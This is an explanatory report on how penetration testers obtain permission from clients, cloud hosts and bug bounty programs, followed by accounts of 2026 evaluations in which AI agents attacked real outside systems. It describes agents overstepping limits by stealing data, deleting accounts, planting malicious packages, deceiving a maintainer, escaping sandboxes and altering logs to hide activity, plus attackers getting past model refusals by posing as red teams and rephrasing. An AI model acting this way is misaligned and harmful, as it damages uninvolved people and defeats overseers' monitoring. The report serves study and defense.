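If Alder Books rents the servers for its shop, the testers also need provider consent, which is permission from the company that hosts the client's systems. Some providers decide on each test separately, while others publish rules under which customers may test without asking.

### Why a client cannot consent for its host

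A cloud company usually divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and rents them to different customers. The virtual machines behave like separate computers but share a processor and a network connection. If Alder's testers flooded the shop with requests, they could slow a clinic's booking system on the same hardware. If they found a way out of Alder's virtual machine, they might reach the clinic's records. Alder can't accept those risks on the clinic's behalf, and it probably doesn't know that the clinic is there.

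In *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, an earlier version of its cloud rules, Microsoft explained that customers must test only their own assets because the infrastructure is shared. OnePlan, a much smaller company that runs software online for its customers, gives the same reason in almost the same words.

A cloud provider can also give a server's address to somebody else after a customer shuts the server down. In Auth0's *AWS Increases Security Scan Freedom*, George Vauter, an engineer at the login company, describes a security team that receives a report about one of its addresses and finds that the address now belongs to a stranger. Testers using a scope list that was right when Alder signed it could therefore test another company's server a week later. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told customers in the 2019 version of its *Penetration Testing* to check who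 currently held every address before they began.

### From request forms to published rules

Until 2019, AWS customers had to request permission for each test. *Support*, the testing firm Rhino Security Labs' guide for its clients, describes the request form. Customers had to identify each virtual machine, database and load balancer that the tests might affect, and give the testers' source addresses, a phone number, and the most traffic the testers expected to send. AWS did not allow tests of its smallest machines. Customers reached the form through their AWS root account, the login with full control over everything in the account.

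Auth0 changed its software often and had more than 120 AWS accounts. Vauter says that getting AWS's approval and then scanning everything in the allotted time limited the company to monthly or quarterly scans. A weakness that appeared the day after a scan could go unnoticed for months. After AWS dropped the approval requirement, Auth0 built a system that scanned continuously, and within a week it had found over 3,800 public addresses in use.

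Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests on Azure, its cloud platform, on June 15, 2017. AWS did the same in early 2019 for eight groups of services, including virtual machines and databases. It still required requests for more unusual exercises and warned that a reply could take up to seven days, because a person reviewed each request.

### What the large providers allow today

AWS describes its current procedure on its help site, and Google answers the same question in its *Cloud Security FAQ*. The table compares their main rules with Microsoft's.

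| Provider | Allowed without asking | Forbidden | How to run a denial-of-service simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Penetration tests of resources in the customer's own account | Tests of AWS's own services and infrastructure | Through an approved partner, or by special request |
| Microsoft Azure | Tests of resources that the customer owns, including port scans and web application tests | Using other people's passwords, or sending excessive automated traffic | Through an approved partner |
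| Google Cloud | Tests that affect only the customer's own projects | Tests that affect other customers' applications | The FAQ has no separate procedure |

The list of AWS services has grown since 2019. A later copy in SK C&C's *Requirements for Conducting Performance Testing within AWS* adds Fargate, which runs packaged programs without the customer managing a server. That copy lists nine services, although SK C&C still wrote "eight" above it.

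At AWS, whether a security exercise needs approval can depend on what it is called. Customers can order a penetration test without asking, but AWS asks them to submit a request for red-team exercises, simulated phishing, malware testing and capture-the-flag exercises. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the attacker must retrieve hidden text from a target built for practice. An operator who runs an AI agent against such a target at AWS should therefore have an approval on file, even though the operator built the target.

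The 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* also sets rules for tools. Testers may crash a program if an exploit requires it. But if a tool can cause a denial of service in other ways, the tester must be able to switch that function off, and the customer must confirm beforehand that the tool is safe. A customer can do this for a scanner with a settings page, but an AI agent may write a new attack program halfway through the test, which the customer can't check beforehand.

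Microsoft lets outside firms test a customer's systems only with explicit written authorization from the owner of those systems, and it does not give that authorization on the customer's behalf. The Microsoft Security Testing Rules of Engagement also forbid using other people's passwords, including ones that have leaked publicly.

Microsoft encourages testers to try to break out of the shared containers in which it runs some customers' programs, because it wants to know whether the barriers between customers hold. A tester who succeeds must stop at once and report it, without looking at what is behind the barrier.

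Google doesn't require customers to notify it of penetration tests, but its Acceptable Use Policy forbids probing Google's own services for weaknesses unless the customer's contract allows it. The policy also covers customers' use of AI agents, so an operator is still bound by it when an agent chooses the target.

These rules can apply whether the provider hosts the target or the system running the test. AWS's policy covers tests run against or from a customer's resources, and Microsoft applies its rules to anyone who uses Azure to attack systems elsewhere. If an AI security agent runs on Azure and tests a shop hosted at AWS, the operator has to follow both companies' rules.

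### Tests that still need the provider's agreement

Providers have kept the tightest control over tests that could hurt their other customers. A distributed denial-of-service attack uses many machines to flood a target with traffic, and the flood passes through equipment that other customers depend on. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* allows only firms that AWS has approved in advance to simulate one. The customer must own the account that holds the target and subscribe to AWS's paid protection against these attacks.

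The policy also limits the test to 20 gigabits and 50,000 requests per second. The test may send up to 5 million packets per second to CloudFront, which distributes copies of a site across many locations, but only 50,000 to any other type of resource. The traffic may not start inside AWS, and AWS can order the firm to stop at any time. A firm that wants to exceed these limits, or that lacks AWS's approval, must apply at least 14 days ahead. An approved firm that stays within them needs no permission for the individual test, since AWS has already vetted the firm and limited the damage it can do.

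Amazon Connect, a service for running call centers, is stricter still. According to AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, the service does not support security tests by customers because of the "inherent risk of damage". Customers may run load tests, which show how a system copes with heavy use, but only if AWS approves them in writing at least two weeks ahead. They must test between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and name someone AWS can reach throughout. Before approving a test, AWS considers whether the test could affect outsiders or look like abuse. Customers must pay for any damage they cause, even if AWS approved the plan.

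A tester therefore has to know which AWS service a target uses, because a customer may freely test its virtual machines but may not test its call center.

Azure China kept the older procedure for ordinary penetration tests, requiring customers to submit an approval form at least seven days ahead on the grounds that a test can be "indistinguishable from a real attack". But the same page also states, at the start and again for applications hosted on Azure, that customers don't need advance approval. Much of its wording matches Microsoft's page for the rest of the world, so somebody probably added the Chinese requirement without removing the sentences that contradict it. A sensible tester would submit the form, since asking unnecessarily only delays the test by a week, while a customer who tests without approval could lose its account.

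If a host has published nothing about penetration testing, the testers should still get its written consent, because its silence may only mean that nobody there has written a policy.

### Permission addressed to the public

The policies above are for a provider's customers, but an organization can also invite strangers to test its systems. It can publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which describes how outsiders should report weaknesses and often lists the systems they may examine. In a bug bounty program, it also pays for useful reports. Both can give standing permission, which is published in advance and applies to anyone who follows the stated rules.

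Such a program may not cover everything the company owns. Microsoft's testing rules exclude LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard, which have their own procedures. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on November 20, 2026, also exclude recent acquisitions. A tester who worked from a list of Microsoft's subsidiaries would attack systems that the program doesn't cover.

Permission to look for flaws is of little use if the company then sues the person who reports one. Many programs therefore include a safe harbor, a statement that the organization regards good-faith research as authorized and won't take legal action over it. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, argues in its *Safe Harbor FAQ* that unclear laws make such a statement essential.

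In *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them to the authorities, on several conditions. They must go no further than they need to demonstrate a flaw, stop if they encounter user data, and report a possible problem within 72 hours of recognizing it. They may use only their own accounts or accounts they have explicit permission to use. Alder's tester who opened the customer database would have had to follow much the same rule about data, but under Alder's contract with the firm.

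Microsoft's safe harbor also covers accidental violations of its bounty rules if the researcher acted in good faith. Microsoft alone judges good faith, and it gives significant weight to whether the researcher asked first. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* likewise advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

AWS and Microsoft warn that their safe harbors don't bind third parties. AWS adds that customers who invite researchers to test their systems can authorize testing only within their own accounts and resources. If Alder hosted the bookshop on AWS and ran a bug bounty, it could authorize researchers to look for flaws in the bookshop but not to attack AWS itself.

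#### The Justice Department's policy

The US Department of Justice announced in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The department defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The results must be used mainly to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. The department warned that calling something research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as those who find flaws to extort the owner.

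Companies have borrowed the definition, sometimes with changes. IBM (2025) uses most of it in its safe harbor policy but leaves out correcting a flaw, and requires researchers to avoid harming IBM as well. An agent that found a weakness and patched it might meet the department's definition but not IBM's.

The 2022 policy directs prosecutors to decline certain cases, but it doesn't give anyone permission to enter a computer. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out that the policy has no effect on civil liability, so the owner can still sue. It would not have helped the testers in Iowa either, because the county charged them under state law.

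According to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions*, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be. The policy should not protect a criminal who gets an AI agent to attack a bank by describing the attack as research, because the criminal did not intend research. An operator who honestly ordered research would have a better argument, though the agent might still do something the operator never intended.

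#### The security.txt file

A researcher first has to find the policy. *RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich) defines a text file called security.txt that an organization can put at a fixed location on its website. Each line contains a field name, a colon and a value, so a program can read it easily. The file must give a contact for reports and an expiry date, preferably less than a year away. It can also link to the organization's disclosure policy.

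Alder's file might look like this:

```
Contact: mailto:security@alder.example
Expires: 2027-06-30T00:00:00Z
Policy: https://alder.example/disclosure-policy
```

An AI agent could fetch the file in one request but should not treat it as permission. In a section called "No Implied Permission for Testing", Foudil and Shafranovich warn researchers not to infer permission from the file's presence or a refusal from its absence. Any permission would be in the linked policy. They also allow for a new field that would state permission directly, but none of the eight fields they define does so.

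The file also applies only to the exact domain or address where the researcher found it. A file at alder.example does not cover stock.alder.example, the subdomain that Alder's testers came across on Tuesday night, unless Alder's policy extends to it.

A file on the target's website doesn't prove that the target's owner wrote it. Someone who has broken into the site can replace the file or redirect visitors to another one. On a site where many people can create pages, an ordinary user may be able to claim the file's location before the owner does. Foudil and Shafranovich recommend that organizations sign the file digitally, and make researchers responsible for checking that they trust the key. They also warn that a file may be deliberately malformed to attack the software that reads it. A planted file could also contain instructions that a language model might follow. The harness could reduce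 this risk by extracting the fields and discarding everything else.

### What programs allow AI tools to do

The recent rules on AI mostly cover the reports it produces. In its November 2026 terms, Microsoft requires researchers to verify their findings and take responsibility for anything an AI tool helped them write. It may suspend or remove people who submit many reports that no human has validated. A scanner's output doesn't qualify for a bounty without further analysis showing that the flaw is exploitable.

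Before AI agents became common, Foudil and Shafranovich warned that publishing a file with a contact address would attract automated reports that nobody had analyzed. They advised organizations to weigh the work of reading those reports before publishing one.

Other rules limit the testing itself. Microsoft's ban on automated tests that generate excessive traffic, for example, applies to both scanners and AI agents. An agent is more likely to break it by accident because it can run many tools at once without a break. Microsoft gives no figure for "excessive", so the operator would have to choose one.

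In pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), the makers of an AI testing tool examined what bug bounty programs permit. They have a product to sell, but that also gives them a reason to find out what would get it banned. On May 6 they collected the records of all 590 programs visible to one researcher's HackerOne account. They argue that an autonomous tester must now find bugs, comply with a written conduct policy, and avoid spoiling a program for the next researcher. The research papers they had read about such agents ignored the last two requirements. They also expect other platforms to follow HackerOne in updating their rules.

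In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which protects people who test AI systems. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's policy and an earlier HackerOne safe harbor. Operators could easily misread it as permission for AI systems to test other things, but someone who points an AI agent at an ordinary website would need to rely on that website's own policy.

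### What an agent can learn for itself

An AI agent can check a published policy without relying on the requester's word. Suppose someone asks an agent to test Alder's shop and says that the hosting company has no objection. The agent can look up the shop's address in a public registry. If the address belongs to Microsoft, the agent can read on Microsoft's website that Alder may test its own resources, that an outside firm needs Alder's written authorization, and that the agent must not flood anything. If the requester hasn't supplied that authorization, the agent has a good reason to ask for it.

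Permission published on Microsoft's website is better evidence than a PDF attached to the request, because the requester can't edit the website. A dishonest operator could still use the harness to show the agent a fake page, but an ordinary customer of an AI testing service doesn't control the harness.

A bug bounty can be even more useful because it gives permission to anyone who meets its conditions. If Alder publishes one that covers shop.alder.example and allows automated tools, the agent doesn't need to know whether the requester works for Alder. The agent can stay within the published scope and refuse to go further without separate evidence that Alder agreed.

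The requester must still be eligible for the program. Microsoft excludes its own employees, people under 14 and residents of countries under US sanctions, among others. It also expects researchers to have their employer's permission to take part. The agent can read these conditions but usually can't tell whether the requester meets them. It can only ask, or rely on the operator to check identities when people sign up.

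An agent also needs the current version of the policy. Google replaced the July 1, 2025 version of its Acceptable Use Policy with one dated February 9, 2026, and has since replaced that one too. Microsoft's earlier rules banned network-intensive fuzzing (sending a program large amounts of malformed input) except on a customer's own virtual machines. The current rules still encourage fuzzing on those machines, but the ban no longer mentions an exception.

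Outdated pages can mislead people and language models. Rhino Security Labs still hosts its guide to the AWS form, with a notice at the top that it is out of date. A model trained on such pages might require a form that AWS abolished years ago, or treat a provider's withdrawn permission as current. An agent should therefore fetch the policy when the test begins, save a dated copy, and check it again if the test runs for weeks.

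Even a current policy can be hard for a machine to apply. Microsoft forbids "any post-compromise or post-exploit actions" in its testing rules, such as moving from one machine to another. Read literally, this would end every penetration test on Azure at the first successful exploit. In its Azure guide, Microsoft more sensibly applies the ban only to actions against its own services, but it also says that the testing rules are authoritative. An experienced tester would probably follow the guide and, if anything important depended on that reading, check with Microsoft. A program that enforced the rule literally would stop, while an agent that interpreted rules too freely might disregard one that Microsoft meant.

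A provider's policy can't show an agent whether the requester is the customer. Microsoft's policy lets Alder test its own servers, but an attacker targeting Alder could accurately quote and link to the same policy. The agent could verify the quotation and still have no evidence that Alder wanted a test. AWS's old approval form came closer to providing that evidence, because the customer reached it through the root account and listed the machines and the testers' addresses. Since 2019, AWS customers have had no such approval to show for an ordinary penetration test.

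## What did AI agents do in tests that gave them no stated scope?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations during capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four such incidents in its own testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another in July. Anthropic's prompts didn't state which systems were in scope, and AISI's didn't forbid using the internet or deceiving outsiders. Both organizations later replayed the runs with small changes, such as a notice denying permission, to see what would have stopped the agents.

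### The four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic published its main assessment in September 2026. The same outside firm had built all four exercises. In each, Anthropic gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a flag from a target machine. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. It set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Four models attacked outside systems in a total of seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

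Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the practice target without finding the user's name. It then came across a real company named almost the same as the fictional one and attacked its website. It downloaded every user's email address, read user data, deleted an account and copied chat histories, stopping only when the site no longer responded. In the other three runs, the model attacked the same company.

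Claude Mythos 5 read in a document in its exercise that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It decided to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To open an account, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before finding a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems, probably all security scanners, had already installed it. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

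The exercise automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for it on the internet, mistook neighboring machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope, and stopped.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut itself off from its target by giving the machine an address that another machine was using. It tried to abort the task eight times during the run, but a mistake in the harness had disabled the abort command. Meanwhile, it broke into an outsider's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information.

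Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A review of about 141,000 runs found the first three incidents. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The fourth incident came to light in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe.

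### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Anthropic reasoned that a false statement about the internet had misled the models, so they had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as simulated. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

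By September, Anthropic had withdrawn most of this. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from its run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The research model's restraint also seemed to be due to chance, because when the researchers replayed its run from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

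Anthropic now attributes the attacks to two faults in the models as well as to the misconfiguration. The first is what it calls biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The second is recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when that could cause harm.

The July account also suggested that the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated what was in and out of scope. The replays provide some evidence on whether that is true.

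### Telling Opus 4.7 that it lacked permission

In a replay, researchers cut a transcript shortly before a harmful action, edit what the model has seen, and let the model continue from there. They repeat this many times and count how often the model attacks. When a replay lasts several turns, a second model simulates the tools' responses, so nothing reaches a real system.

Opus 4.7 had acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. When asked during replays whether it was dealing with a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It treated the company as part of the exercise anyway, because the names matched and the site was reachable. The researchers therefore tried one edit that gave more evidence that the company was real, and others that showed that the model had no permission.

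| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Total acting against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| Domain record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| Banner on the company's system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

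The domain record made almost no difference. The banner cut the more aggressive actions by about 90%, but the model still read something in a fifth of the replays. Some of that was harmless browsing of public pages, which the figures don't separate from reading users' data.

The operator's note worked every time, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't show why it did better than the banner. The note was more forceful, and it came from the operator, while the banner appeared in the output of a system under attack. The number of replays may also have been small, since all the percentages would fit 48 replays of each version. In that case, the 2.1% is a single replay.

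Without prompting from the researchers, the model's reasoning included questions about who owned the site or whether it had authorization in only 1.5% of re-runs. When the researchers asked directly whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time and was unsure the rest of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it didn't have permission.

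That second question strongly hints at the right answer, so the perfect score probably overstates the model's ability. But the model had no new facts when it changed its answer. In an exchange that Anthropic published, Opus 4.7 first put the probability that it was authorized at 95% because it believed it was in a capture-the-flag exercise. After the follow-up, it listed actions it should not have taken, including deleting what was probably a real user's account, and stopped pursuing the flag. A human tester has a letter confirming authorization before the test begins.

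### Reminding Mythos 5 of the scope

Mythos 5 mostly described its surroundings as a simulation, so the researchers first added clearer evidence of the real internet to the tool outputs, such as genuine certificate information. In replays from just before the model committed to its PyPI plan, this raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, about the same as before the change. In one replay, it noted that the package index looked real and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

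A flat statement in the output that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica was more effective. With that line present, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the hosts, services and accounts named in its task were in scope, and that it must not touch anything else. The reminder's effect depended heavily on how recently the model had received it.

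| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can outweigh an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. If the effect is general, it is a serious problem for anyone who states the scope once and leaves an agent to work for a day. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in this run.

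However, the researchers inserted these reminders into a run that had already gone wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a scope list in the first message would have kept the model from forming the PyPI plan.

The reminder has an advantage over evidence about the target because it doesn't depend on the model correctly identifying its environment. Opus 4.7 described its target as real and permitted, while Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. A rule against touching anything unlisted would have excluded both models' targets.

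### Giving an agent a way to stop

Two of the four models had lost their targets before they attacked anyone else. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an extra instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made it impossible. To do so, the model had to issue a command and give a valid justification. When the replay started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

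This makes the broken abort command in the Opus 4.6 run look important. Anthropic is less worried about that incident than the others, mainly because the model tried so often to give up. Even so, the model never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission to attack the outside machine, and it always said yes when asked if it was authorized.

Training may also affect whether a model stops. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It trained another version without these exercises and penalized it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it but now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. The penalty for questions may matter too, though Anthropic does not single it out, because a model can't easily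 tell beforehand whether a question about scope will seem unnecessary.

### Newer models and the limits of replays

Anthropic also built new simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside a stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

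These results count against the July suggestion that a clear scope would probably have been enough, at least for Mythos 5. But the true rates may well be lower, because an automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to draw out bad behavior. Also, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had also written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

The replays of the original incidents avoid some of this artificiality, but they start from a transcript in which a model has already behaved badly, which may encourage more of the same. The made-up tool replies may also be unconvincing, and Anthropic relied on other models to classify most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between versions of a replay, such as the fall from 69% to 23%, than in any single rate.

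The replays are even weaker evidence about newer models, because each model had to continue from another model's actions, usually for one turn. Opus 5 always held back when it took over at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its PyPI plan, but it almost always went ahead when it took over where the research model had begun acting against its neighbors.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

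UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated company network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

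In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the worst run, which lasted more than a day. Mythos 5 detected that a server in the simulated network occasionally contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It planned to put malicious code into a public project on GitHub and wait for the server to download it. It submitted the code, and when the project's maintainer objected, it used fake identities to press for approval. It also emailed people malicious files, hid instructions meant for other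 people's AI coding tools, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI's security team discovered the attack on July 28 when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI shut down every run within about an hour.

Deutscher reports that UK AISI had prohibited the agents from using certain hacking methods, and that Mythos 5 kept to those rules until its first attempts failed. But AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). Before the incident, it wasn't clear to AISI that a model with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Agents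 misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

#### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run for AISI from just before the model submitted its code. During a long task, the harness periodically has the model summarize its work, because the full record becomes too long for the model to read at once. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information showing or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.

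After about four edits, when the researchers asked about the attack, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

The result resembles what Anthropic found with Opus 4.7. An explicit prohibition had a large effect, while facts that would lead a person to conclude the attack was wrong had little. Three failures in 25 are still too many for an agent that can attack strangers, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators would normally state the scope in the prompt rather than in a summary of earlier work.

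Mythos 5 wasn't the only model whose actions contradicted its answers. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will stay in scope just because it answers sensibly when asked about it.

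Deutscher quotes Anthropic's hypothesis that the model's summaries and earlier actions suggest to it that someone has approved its current path. If that is right, an agent can treat its own notes as a kind of authorization, although a human tester's notes don't authorize anything.

#### METR's reviews

Anthropic and AISI have brought in METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic agreed to give it transcripts and access to employees for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts for a separate review. METR had already investigated the OpenAI incident, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An outside review would be particularly useful because Anthropic is judging its own models and AISI is judging its own test.

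### What a human tester's documents would have added

Human testers normally leave unlisted systems alone, but the agents in these tests treated whatever they could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic's prompts encouraged this by describing the environment without setting a limit. When the statement "you have no internet access" turned out to be false, the models had no rule limiting which systems they could test, whereas a list of permitted addresses would still have applied.

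The rules that Alder Books' testers followed with the unlisted subdomain would have required Opus 4.7 to report the company with the matching name and leave it alone. Even if someone had mistakenly put that company on the list, a rule like Alder's against copying or changing customer data would have forbidden most of the actions that caused the damage.

The PyPI case is less clear because Anthropic thinks registering the missing package may have been an intended solution. A human tester could have read the fictional company's instructions the same way. But the tester's documents should have listed any outside services included in the exercise, and a tester who didn't see PyPI listed would have asked. Anthropic also couldn't have authorized the upload without PyPI's consent.

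Rules of engagement would also have covered the lost targets, because they name a contact. When the research model's machine shut down, a human tester would have phoned that contact to ask whether the test was over. The Opus 4.6 model had only its abort command, which was broken.

The most relevant clause for AISI is TrustedSec's suggested clause on whether testers may deceive staff. To write one, AISI would have had to decide whether it wanted social engineering and, if so, against whom. The clause could not have permitted deceiving a volunteer who maintains a public project, because neither AISI nor its fictional company could consent for that person. GSA's rule against altering logs to hide activity would have prohibited the later attempt to make the attack look harmless.

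Proper documents would also have helped the companies in these incidents. Unlike Alder's defenders, they had no list of testers' addresses and no number to call, and even a company that noticed the intrusion would have had no reason to contact Anthropic.

### Whether isolation was the missing safeguard

Many people would reply that these tests needed a sealed network more than better paperwork. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. Given the lack of sandboxing and the disabled filters, Willison (2026) called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".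 The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain, since one partner had built all of Anthropic's faulty exercises.

For practice exercises, this reply is largely right. The target is fictional, so the agent doesn't need to reach anyone else's systems, and any tools can be supplied in advance. A network barrier also keeps working, whereas Anthropic's scope reminder lost its effect after three turns. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

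But Anthropic had intended to isolate its exercises. Neither it nor its partner knew the barrier was missing until July, months after the first attack. Barriers can also fail, as OpenAI's did when its models exploited a previously unknown weakness. In Anthropic's simulated tests of tasks that couldn't be completed inside a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. If an agent gets out, its instructions about scope may be the only restraint left.

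A penetration test of a real company can't take place in a sealed network. An agent testing Alder's shop has to reach it over the internet, where the agent will also find the payment processor and possibly other companies' servers. The operator could block every connection except those to Alder's 16 addresses, but would first need the list of addresses and evidence that Alder had the right to list them.

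Monitoring software also needs a stated scope. Anthropic tested a classifier that its coding product uses to block dangerous actions. It would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed. A separate monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation misled it too. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. A monitor with a list of permitted targets could have checked the addresses instead of judging whether the agent's explanation was plausible.

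## Does vetting the requester replace proof that the target agreed?

An agent can be misled by accident, as when Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, or on purpose by criminals, who often describe an attack as an authorized test. Anthropic and OpenAI now check who their users are before letting them do much offensive security work, just as clients have long vetted human testers.

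### Attacks presented as tests

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The spies got Claude Code to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own.

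Anthropic doesn't describe any particular refusal. It noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long, and over the next ten days it banned accounts and notified affected organizations.

The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The spies mostly made decisions, such as when to move from scanning to breaking in and which stolen data to keep. The person approving the most serious steps was the attacker, so the approvals did nothing to protect the targets, even though they might have made the operation look like a well-run test to an observer.

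A much less skilled attacker used the same story. In June 2026, the malware researchers at OALABS described him in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. He ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner copied his files and gave them to OALABS. The files contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

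The attacker presented every request as part of an authorized red-team exercise. Across all those sessions, Claude blocked him nine times and Codex blocked him once. After a block, he usually rephrased the request in milder words and emphasized the authorization more.

According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from data he had already stolen. The models blocked the break-ins themselves much less often. They often flagged the requests about making money as something a real red team wouldn't ask, but he eventually got a list of suggestions anyway.

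These models were at least a generation old when OALABS wrote, so newer ones might have refused more often. But OALABS argues against simply making models stricter, because honest testers make the same requests as attackers and already run into mistaken refusals. It says the only difference between a red-team exercise and a ransomware attack is often "who pays for the report", and doubts that even people can reliably tell the two apart.

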